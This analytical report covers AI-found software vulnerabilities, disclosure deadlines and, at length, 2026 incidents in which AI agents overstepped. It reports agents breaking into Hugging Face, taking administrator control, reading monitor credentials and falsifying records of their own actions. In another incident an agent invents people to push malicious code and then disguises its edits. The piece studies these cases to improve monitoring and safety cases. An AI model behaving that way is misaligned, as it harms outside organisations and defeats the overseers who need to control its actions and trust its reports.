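Reviewers also apply different standards. A security firm checks whether a bug is real, while a maintainer considers whether it endangers anyone when the program is used as intended. For example, a program might crash when its owner gives it a corrupted settings file. The bug is real, but an attacker who can already change the owner's settings gains little from it.

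Anthropic's published accuracy rate uses the firms' standard. The firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, or 94.2%. The confirmed findings include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer will probably never fix. Anthropic says the rate is only a rough guide and that the number of patches is more reliable. The curl results show how reports fare without outside review. They do not refute the rate, because VulnCheck attributes them to OSS Scanner, a newer Anthropic service that sends reports to maintainers without that review.

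Claude also exaggerates severity. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. For a volunteer with little time, this is almost as bad as a false report, because she has to read ten reports marked serious to find the five or so that are.

OSS Scanner addresses Anthropic's shortage of reviewers by moving much of the review work to maintainers. Anthropic acknowledges that the reports can overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong. But the service is voluntary, projects can pause it, and Anthropic intends it for teams that can already keep up with verified reports. Overloaded volunteers therefore avoid receiving more reports, but their software is searched less thoroughly.

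### Companies that repair their own code

Software flaws get fixed faster when the organisation that finds them also owns the code. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that customers used one of its commercial tools to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws it had sent them. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that Google patched 62 flaws that an unreleased Claude model had found in Chrome.

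A company like Google can tell its engineers to drop other work to fix a flaw. They know the code, can change it without anyone's permission and can send the fix to users through automatic updates. A volunteer maintainer may first hear of a flaw in an email from a stranger, and has to read it after a day job. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

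The October survey complicates the contrast between companies and open-source projects. Its figures suggest that partners and Anthropic had found about 135,000 verified flaws and released 9,300 patches, a ratio of about 7%, compared with 12% for flaws reported to open-source projects. More than 33,000 of the flaws were high or critical, and over 70% of these would have remained even if every patch had fixed a different one. The comparison is rough, because one patch can fix several flaws and some partners may not have reported all their patches. Still, owning the code is evidently not enough for a company to repair thousands of flaws found within a few months.

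Open-source projects are getting some help. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that in June the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a shared security response team for critical projects, with about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic promises $35 million in credits to organisations that patch open-source software or automate parts of the work. The credits pay for AI that can draft patches and discard bad reports, but not for maintainers to take time off from their jobs to decide whether a patch is safe to release.

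Defenders can also reduce the number of flaws that need individual attention. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* covers a study in which Anthropic used Claude to look for code that strangers can reach without good reason. One of the 25 projects was OpenSSH, which people use to log in to distant computers. It let anyone who connected reach 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature before checking whether the owner had switched that feature on. OpenSSH's developers then made a change that stops strangers from reaching about 20% of the code they could reach before. This makes every undiscovered flaw in that part of the code much harder to attack, without anyone having to find, verify or patch it.

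This seems a better use of maintainers' limited time than handling another thousand bug reports, at least where a project has features that few people use. It also remains more effective as AI improves. A more capable attacker may find flaws that today's defenders missed, but still has to reach the code that contains them.

### The 30-day deadline

Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maintainer privately and publishes it after a fixed period, which has usually been 90 days. Secrecy gives the maintainer time to write a patch, and the deadline discourages her from ignoring the report. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, from 1 January 2027 the company will aim to publish high-severity and critical flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or when a patch appears if that is sooner.

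According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Anthropic argues that the old 90-day deadline assumed that people write fixes at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic says neither assumption still holds, because AI now helps write patches and it increasingly sees different searchers find the same flaw. If criminals will soon find the flaw too, waiting 90 days to disclose it mostly keeps the information from defenders.

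The argument for shortening the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 depends on how often criminals find flaws on their own. Suppose maintainers repair 60 of 100 flaws within 30 days and another 20 by day 90. The 90-day deadline makes 20 unrepaired flaws public, and the 30-day deadline makes 40 public unless maintainers speed up. If criminals have a 10% chance each month of finding any given flaw, they would find at most eight of those 40 between day 30 and day 90, so publishing all 40 would help them considerably. If the monthly chance is 50%, they would find up to 30 anyway, and secrecy would do little good.

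A shorter deadline could still be right at the lower rate if it made maintainers much faster, but that is doubtful. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average can only cover flaws they had finished patching, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Anthropic is also holding serious reports that have passed 90 days without a fix or publication, and it is now giving those maintainers a final 30 days. A volunteer who could not meet a three-month deadline is unlikely to meet a one-month deadline just because a company changed its policy.

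The exceptions make the change less strict. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic will negotiate separate timetables for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet standards. It says it will agree on a workable pace with a project before sending it many reports, and it includes a suggested patch where it can. After a patch appears, it will normally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, instead of the current 45.

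That last change may hurt users most, because less capable attackers need the technical details and will now get them two weeks earlier. A capable attacker may not need them, as Ament and colleagues' work on Firefox showed. Where installation takes months, many users will not benefit when a maintainer meets the new deadline.

### Organisations that cannot keep up

A town's water utility probably wrote none of the software it runs, so it can't repair flaws itself, and it may have one technician to install the vendors' patches. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the money, staff and time for adequate defence. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to research by Moody's.

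Early access did little for smaller organisations at first. Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic required them to keep their discoveries confidential. Critics objected that this could leave smaller organisations exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. For example, a bank that found a flaw in a remote-login program could have protected itself while a hospital using the same program knew nothing about it. Anthropic then let partners share findings with others, provided they did so responsibly.

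The AI companies have since offered access more widely. OpenAI plans subsidised models for water systems, electricity providers and local governments. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the safeguards on the company's public models block most cyber work, so it runs a programme for vetted security professionals, which now has several levels of access. In a test that ETV Bharat describes, Anthropic set Claude Opus 5.5 ten complex attack tasks five times each. The safeguards blocked all 50 attempts when Claude had no special access, and 46 when it had access meant for defensive work. With access meant for authorised attacks, Claude completed 34, about as many as with no safeguards.

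On that evidence, Anthropic can give a hospital's technician useful defensive tools without giving a thief who steals her password a complete hacking system. But a model that lists 300 weaknesses in a water utility's network is of little use to a technician who has time to fix only three a week. Anthropic (2026) seems to recognise this in a programme from October that sends engineers as well as AI models to protect the computers behind power grids, water systems and transport. It also concedes that Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Engineers on site are probably what weak organisations need most, but they are the hardest part of the programme to expand.

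Anthropic recommends safer default settings, detailed logs and a second proof of identity at login, none of which requires a patch. These measures are long established and suit organisations with few staff. A second proof of identity guards against the misuse of valid accounts, one of the common starting points in the NCSC's incident figures. Such defences also stay useful for longer than a patch, which fixes only one flaw. A login check hinders any attacker who has bought a password, whichever AI that attacker uses.

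### What attackers have done with the flaws

Attackers have made little recorded use of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 it traced to the company. One was a critical flaw in Ghost, a program for running blogs and newsletters, that could let a stranger read a site's database without logging in. Brinqa, a security company, likewise reports in its monthly reviews that discoveries of flaws have hit record levels since April while exploitation has stayed flat, though it sells tools for deciding which flaws to fix and so has a commercial interest in that pattern.

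The low figure could mean that the danger was exaggerated, as VulnCheck concludes, and Claude's tendency to overrate severity supports that reading. But it could also mean that telling maintainers first worked as intended, and they repaired the flaws before criminals learned of them. If that worked perfectly, no flaws would be exploited, just as if none had been worth attacking.

The sample is also limited because VulnCheck can only trace flaws that have become public, which are the ones most likely to have patches. The dangerous flaws are the several thousand that Anthropic has reported but maintainers have not fixed, and those that criminals have found and kept secret. An attack using one of these may go undiscovered for months, and investigators may then be unable to tell whether AI found the flaw.

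The lack of a clear rise in recorded exploitation is evidence against the strongest predictions. If thousands of critical flaws had been easy to find and profitable to attack, some increase should have appeared by September. It is weaker evidence about the period since August, because criminals have had only a short time to use GLM-5.3.

### Counting attacks that never happened

Defenders can record an attack that they stop partway. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and prevent a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account. The bank knows what the criminal attempted and roughly how much money it saved. When a maintainer patches a flaw before anyone attacks it, there is no attempt to record.

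The value of that patch depends on whether an attacker would have found the flaw, used it and succeeded. There is some evidence on whether others would have found the same flaws. In the sample of 97 serious findings, 11 duplicated known issues or other findings, and Garrity counted 18 published findings that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them. If a criminal search overlapped with Claude's by 10%, about 63 of 629 patches would have fixed flaws that criminals were going to find. If half the affected computers had installed the patches, the benefit would be about half as large. Nobody knows what criminals have found, so the overlap could be much higher or lower.

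Better data on overlap could also show whether defenders are running out of flaws to find, as they do in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Biologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. If two independent searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws and have $m$ in common, the total number is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one team finds 200 flaws, another finds 300, and 60 of these are the same. The second team found 30% of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about 30% of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 1,000. Together the teams have found 440, so about 560 remain. If the overlap were 150 instead, the estimated total would be 400, with about 50 left to find.

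Anthropic's remark that rediscovery is becoming more common is therefore mildly encouraging. But the estimate assumes the two searches are independent, and two teams using similar models will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. They would then think they had found nearly all the flaws when they had found only those their models could detect.

A controlled comparison would give a better estimate of how many attacks scanning prevents. Anthropic reviews applications to OSS Scanner individually. If it had more suitable applicants than it could serve at once, it could admit some of them in random order and compare attacks on the projects that joined early with attacks on those that waited. But recorded attacks are rare. At VulnCheck's rate of two exploited flaws in 442, researchers who followed 2,000 flaws would expect about nine attacks, and even if scanning prevented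 half of them, the difference could easily be due to chance. Reporting may improve now that European rules, in force since 11 September, require manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours, although this will make recorded attacks rise for a while even if actual attacks do not.

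## Oversight of AI agents in use

AI developers can also miss attacks that their own agents carry out. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real organisations, and the people responsible for the agents did not notice for between a few days and several months. In the two cases with the fullest records, the evidence was already in the developer's logs or alerts, but either nobody had looked at it or somebody had looked and let the agents continue.

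### How long the incidents went unnoticed

Most of the incidents happened during hacking tests, which developers run with some safeguards switched off to find out what a model can do.

| Incident | Unauthorised action | Developer or tester noticed | Others told | Delay before noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | 9 days |
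| Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | From April | 23–24 July | The organisations on 27 July, the public on 30 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| AISI's hacking test | 25–28 July | 28 July | The public on 4 August | Up to 3 days |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had told law enforcement. It did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI began investigating after an internal alarm on 19 July and found the connection to its own models a day later.

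Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement. It began on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing. The transcripts had existed for months, so Anthropic could have avoided most of the delay by searching them earlier.

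AISI's own security team detected the incident there, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the alarm came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitor watching the test as it ran. Such a monitor might have caught the agents days earlier.

### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had at least three warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a hacking test and identified the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

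On 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded an internal service, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early the next day. The managers in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were cooperating.

OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI to monitor models' written reasoning and actions. This monitoring had previously focused on coding agents inside the company rather than on research tests. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

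That may well be true, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack in detail, and it is easier to build an alarm for a known attack than for the next one. Staff had already received an alarm two weeks before the attack, so an earlier alarm would not have been enough by itself. The new rule that work pauses unless someone can show the alarm is false is probably the more important change. Under that rule, staff on 27 June would have had to justify continuing the test rather than stopping it.

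Oversight also depends on how quickly people respond to an alarm. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alarm and the first attempts to stop the test. During that delay, more than two and a half hours after the alarm, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised it. A team that met the new one-hour target would have stopped the agents before they read the secrets.

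The monitor's drawback is false alarms. If it raised 100 a day and each took half an hour to rule out, OpenAI would need 50 hours of skilled work a day, with staff available at all hours. A company under that pressure will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive or let staff dismiss alarms more quickly.

### Reading what the agents wrote

Even a diligent overseer could not have read everything the agents wrote. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, records more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' main message board in about five days. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 24 working days to read them all. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages in total.

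The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits to analyse the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". Their AI classifier found 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, but missed at least one case that the investigators already knew about. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but they could not rule out larger cases, which might be harder to detect.

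The agents were trying to fool the automated program that marked their test, and the investigators saw no sign that they were trying to fool people. The agents also wrote openly about their plans in their reasoning, which made the investigation much easier. If they had been harder to monitor, an overseer might have had only the falsified record to examine.

Agents that recognised the attack was outside their task usually joined it anyway. Of 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. This is a bad sign for using copies of a model to monitor one another, though nobody had asked these agents to act as monitors.

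The report contains little about how well OpenAI responded, because safeguards and the company's response were outside its agreed scope. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how well its new monitoring works.

### How often agents overstepped

AISI's incident is unusual because the total number of runs is known. AISI did 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models and checked every run. Agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs.

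| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would be about 4% to 14%. But the true uncertainty is larger, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left behind instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. The five other models' clean record is also weak evidence after so few runs. If they overstepped in 5% of runs, they would still have about a 10% chance of doing nothing wrong in 44 runs.

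In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI also admits that in several cases the attempt failed only because people were vigilant.

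AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters and never told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. OpenAI's investigation also suggests that impossible tasks encourage this behaviour. Of the 898 tasks in its hacking test, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. But AISI's agents sometimes overstepped even when they had everything they needed.

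Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, or about one in 23,500, compared with AISI's rate of one in 12. Anthropic counted only cases in which a model gained access to real systems, among runs where the model could have reached the internet. AISI counted any unsanctioned action by agents that it had deliberately put online. The two also used different models and tasks. Neither figure measures how often an agent with its normal safeguards would misbehave in an office. OpenAI reports that its models attacked test infrastructure over 100 times less often with the instructions and software that customers get, but calls those experiments preliminary.

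### Incidents that nobody has found

Every figure so far covers only incidents that somebody detected. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The true number is 88 if developers detect half of such cases, and 440 if they detect a tenth. The count also depends on when someone looks. Anthropic's three incidents entered the record in July because that is when Anthropic searched, although the earliest happened in April.

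The same problem makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose developers find half of all incidents within ten days and the other half after 200. Someone who looked at the records 100 days into the year would see only the incidents found quickly and conclude that detection takes ten days at most. The delays in the table above are therefore probably shorter than the delays for all incidents in 2026, some of which may not be found until 2027.

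The most capable agents can also be missing from the known cases. Agents that are clumsy or write openly about their plans are easy to catch, so they may be overrepresented. One of the Hugging Face investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. Random checks would also help. A developer that thoroughly examined 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts each month could estimate how often its ordinary monitor missed something. It would usually miss a problem that occurs in one in 23,500 transcripts, because a sample of 1,000 would include a case only about 4% of the time.

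### When people stop reviewing

The maintainer who refused the malicious code was doing a job that people do less thoroughly as AI writes more software. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.)

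The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
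| Pull requests reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number that people commented on rose from roughly 39 to 65, but the number with no human review rose much faster, from about 11 to about 99.

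This does not seem to have caused an increase in obvious mistakes at the company. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are reassuring about ordinary errors but are much weaker evidence about sabotage, because nobody reverses a well-hidden malicious change until somebody finds it.

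He and colleagues say their estimates of AI's effect are better read as an upper bound than as an industry average. The company was enthusiastic about AI, put no limit on spending for coding tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. The 2.09-fold increase also includes changes that affected everyone at the company. Their main estimate of the part associated with a developer's own use of AI is 1.46 times. The upper bound applies only to extra output, and a company with a smaller increase but fewer experienced reviewers could lose just as much oversight.

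Evidence from elsewhere supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. In a sample of 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that humans typically reviewed AI-written pull requests at a rate about eight percentage points lower than other pull requests, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. For the most automated contributors, the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

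AI reviewers do not get tired and can fill some of the gap. But people still have to decide how to respond to a serious warning, and OpenAI's experience in June suggests that they can respond badly even when the monitor works. Companies could keep human review for the changes that matter most, such as those affecting logins, payments or the monitoring system, and let AI approve the rest.

### What the pauses achieved

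After the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work so they could improve security. This is the closest thing so far to a test of whether developers use extra time to strengthen defences.

OpenAI shut down all training and use of the research model behind the attack on 25 July. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Many other projects stayed paused longer. OpenAI required the strictest security for all work on its Astra models and other hacking-related work, and moved safety research to the new systems first. It also restricted research systems' access to the internet and put risky code in more isolated environments.

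Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. For several weeks, it also stopped riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scores. The news site OODA Loop reported that most of that training had resumed by the start of September, but some was still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic built a monitor that automatically blocks apparent escape attempts and then alerts a person. This avoids the wait for a human decision, which delayed OpenAI by hours on 19 July, but it will also interrupt some legitimate work.

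About 150 Anthropic product engineers also moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that product teams stopped developing new features and that each reassigned team had to meet set criteria for security before returning to its usual work. Gizmodo points out that the moves began in early April, so they were not a response to the incidents. They also did not lead anyone to discover the April incident before July.

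The companies clearly moved quickly to use the time for defence, but it is less clear whether this worked. OpenAI reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused most other work in which its most capable models could use tools. The incident was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed it within about five days, compared with ten in July. That suggests better detection, but containment had failed again about a month after OpenAI announced its first pause.

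Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in early September. The disclosure alone does not show that the company's changes failed, because an incident disclosed after the changes could have happened before them.

The pauses were also partial, because Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Capability therefore kept growing while it repaired its defences. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of such serious misbehaviour, and that monitoring becomes harder as models advance. It has since added a test in which the task has no permitted solution. This test covers the behaviour Anthropic now knows about, but may not catch the next serious failure if it takes a different form.

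### The argument over pacing

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down enough to gain an extra year or two for safety work. He proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking agreement between countries.

The incidents support part of his case. Anthropic says alignment and security need to mature faster than capability, and in July they had not. If companies spread two years of progress over three, a four-month doubling time would become six months. In the simple timing model, AI would then grow fourfold instead of eightfold while developers spent a year building a defence. Several weeks were enough to install new monitors, but neither company had moved all its paused work to safer systems in that time, and the September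 incident still happened.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to. Tying a pause to standards is better than fixing its length, because a company that wasted a year would still have to wait until it met them. This approach depends on somebody setting standards that the company cannot quietly lower. Axios noted that market pressure might end such efforts too soon. It also noted that several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left, and extra time is less useful without people who know how to use it.

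The incidents also provide an argument against slowing AI development. Anthropic did not need a slower industry to search its transcripts, nor did OpenAI need one to stop a test on 27 June. A critic can reasonably say that companies should fix such basic failures before asking the whole industry to slow down. A general slowdown would also delay AI that could help defenders repair software, and if only careful companies took part, less careful ones would catch up.

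Anthropic has responded to that last problem by calling for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing. It would have to be lawful because competitors that agree to limit their output may break competition law, and verifiable because nobody can rely on an agreement that rivals can secretly ignore. Anthropic and OpenAI are also ahead of most of their competitors, so a slowdown could protect their position.

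The basic failures seem to be the weaker part of the critics' case. Companies made those mistakes while moving fast, and AISI says it was too slow to reassess the risks of internet access as models improved. With more time, people would less often have to make decisions about models they barely understand, though their decisions would not necessarily be better. The danger from rivals is a stronger objection and a good reason to make a slowdown conditional on others joining.

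### Safety cases before training

OpenAI has proposed that developers make a safety case before they begin a large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Engineers have long used them for nuclear plants and railways. The important change is that developers would make the case before training, whereas they have usually concentrated their safety checks on the period before release.

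The attack on Hugging Face shows why checking a model just before release can be too late. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so such a check would not have applied to it. OpenAI also found that cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had increased during the model's training.

A safety case made before training has to rest largely on containment and monitoring, because nobody can test the finished model yet. A developer might argue that agents will escape containment in at most 5% of runs, that a monitor will detect 80% of escapes, and that staff will stop 75% of those in time. Staff would then stop 60% of all escapes, leaving uncontrolled agents in at most 2% of runs. Writing the argument down lets a reviewer challenge each number.

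The calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. The agents that escaped in July also obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. If escaped agents could switch off the monitor, the 2% would become 5%. OpenAI now says that companies need several independent controls and should never assume that any one of them is fully reliable. A good safety case would have to show through testing that the safeguards are independent, for example by letting a trusted team try to disable the monitor from inside the test environment.

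The model will also change during training, so the developer should set limits in advance and revisit the safety case when the model crosses them. For example, the developer could pause the run if cheating increases, or if the model scores higher on a hacking test than the containment was built for, and resume once the safety case has been updated. OpenAI says it is introducing thresholds of this kind for reinforcement learning.

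The hardest question is who decides whether a safety case is good enough. OpenAI's on-call staff looked at real evidence on 27 June and judged that a test could continue. A safety case that only the developer reviews could fail in the same way, especially when a delay would leave expensive computers idle. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies would help if the evaluators could see the evidence and delay the run.

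## Biological defence: a trial, delivery times and an expert forecast

Biology is probably the hardest test of the hopeful argument. Nobody can pause an outbreak the way developers can pause a training run, and even if AI speeds up design, protecting people still depends on clinics, factories and deliveries. A slower takeoff gives defenders more years but doesn't shorten vaccine trials. How much those years help depends mostly on what people build before an outbreak starts.

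### Vaccines and the 100-day target

Scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus on 11 January 2020. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first to succeed in a large trial, on 2 December, 326 days later. Moderna, which made a similar vaccine, settled on its design within about two days of seeing the sequence, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved those two days.

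Most of the remaining time went on making doses, testing them and reviewing the results. In Pfizer's main trial, volunteers received two doses three weeks apart, and researchers counted infections only from a week after the second, so no volunteer could contribute to the main result in under 28 days. Researchers then had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus in ordinary life. AI can help choose trial sites and check data, but it can't make an immune system respond faster. Delivery took longer still. A year after Britain's decision, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

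The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to develop, test and make available diagnostics, treatments and vaccines within 100 days, according to GloPID-R (2026), a network of research funders. That would cut the time Covid vaccines took by more than two thirds. Most of the saving would have to come from work done in advance, such as keeping factories on standby and developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses. AI could help substantially with the prototypes, and a slow takeoff would leave time to make and test them.

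The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which monitors the target, warned in January that readiness was increasingly fragile. IPPS's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) lists outbreaks in 2025, including mpox, Ebola and measles, that exposed persistent weaknesses in early detection, coordination and access. Health Policy Watch reports the secretariat's view that a 100-day response is not possible in many regions. ANRS MIE's *Launch of the 5th IPPS Implementation Report of the 100 Days Mission* (2026) also cites uneven investment and a stagnating pipeline of new products. The secretariat's mandate ends in March 2027.

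### Defences that can be ready before the outbreak

If infections double every five days, they double 20 times during even a 100-day wait for a vaccine, which multiplies them about a million-fold. If masks and cleaner air stretch the doubling time to 20 days, infections double five times, a 32-fold increase. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home, so the first figure is too high. But the same formula applies here as for a bank's defence lag, with infections in place of AI capability, and slowing the spread can help as much as speeding up the vaccine.

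Vaccines and most treatments have to match a specific agent, so developers can't finish them until they know which agent it is. Masks and air filters work against many agents, including previously unknown ones, and people can buy and install them years ahead.

| Defence | Must it match the agent? | What AI could speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and most treatments | Yes | Design, choice of candidates | Trials, manufacture, delivery |
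| Screening of DNA orders | Partly | Recognising dangerous sequences | Laws, coverage of all suppliers |
| Early detection | No, if it reads all genetic material | Analysis of samples | Collecting samples, deciding to act |
| Indoor air | No, for airborne agents | Design of cheaper equipment | Installation, building by building |
| Protective equipment | Mostly not | Materials, stock planning | Manufacture, storage, fitting |

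Early detection used to mean testing for known diseases. Newer programmes sequence all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, and look for anything that is spreading. AI can speed up the analysis, but people still have to collect the samples and officials still have to act on ambiguous results. Earlier detection could make a large difference. If infections double every five days, an outbreak detected 15 days earlier will have infected one eighth as many people.

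Installing defences in advance could matter most for indoor air. *Bioweapons*, an online research report, states that far-ultraviolet lamps can inactivate 95% or more of airborne pathogens in occupied rooms without harming people. That is too confident, because results depend on the room and the lamp, and evidence on long-term exposure is limited. Coverage matters at least as much as equipment quality. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and equipment prevents 80% of infections in the places that have it. If half of all infections would happen in those places, each person still infects 1.8 others on average and the outbreak grows. If 90% would happen there, each person infects 0.84 others and the outbreak dies out.

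Protective equipment has a similar problem. A good respirator protects a nurse from an unknown airborne virus from the first day of an outbreak, but only if her hospital bought it beforehand and it fits her. AI does little to speed up buying or fitting. A slower takeoff gives hospitals more annual budgets in which they could buy respirators.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening DNA orders is meant to prevent an outbreak before it can start. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from specialist firms, and careful firms check each order against lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule, whether a person or an AI designed it.

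AI helps both attackers and defenders in biosecurity. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that list-based screening will miss AI-generated agents over time, because a new design may not resemble anything on the list. It recommends using AI to assess what a sequence does. Screeners will have to keep updating their tools, much as spam filters have to be updated when spammers adapt.

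A more basic weakness is that some suppliers are not required to screen at all. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, calls the current arrangement "largely an honor system" and points out that firms that skip the checks may win the order. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

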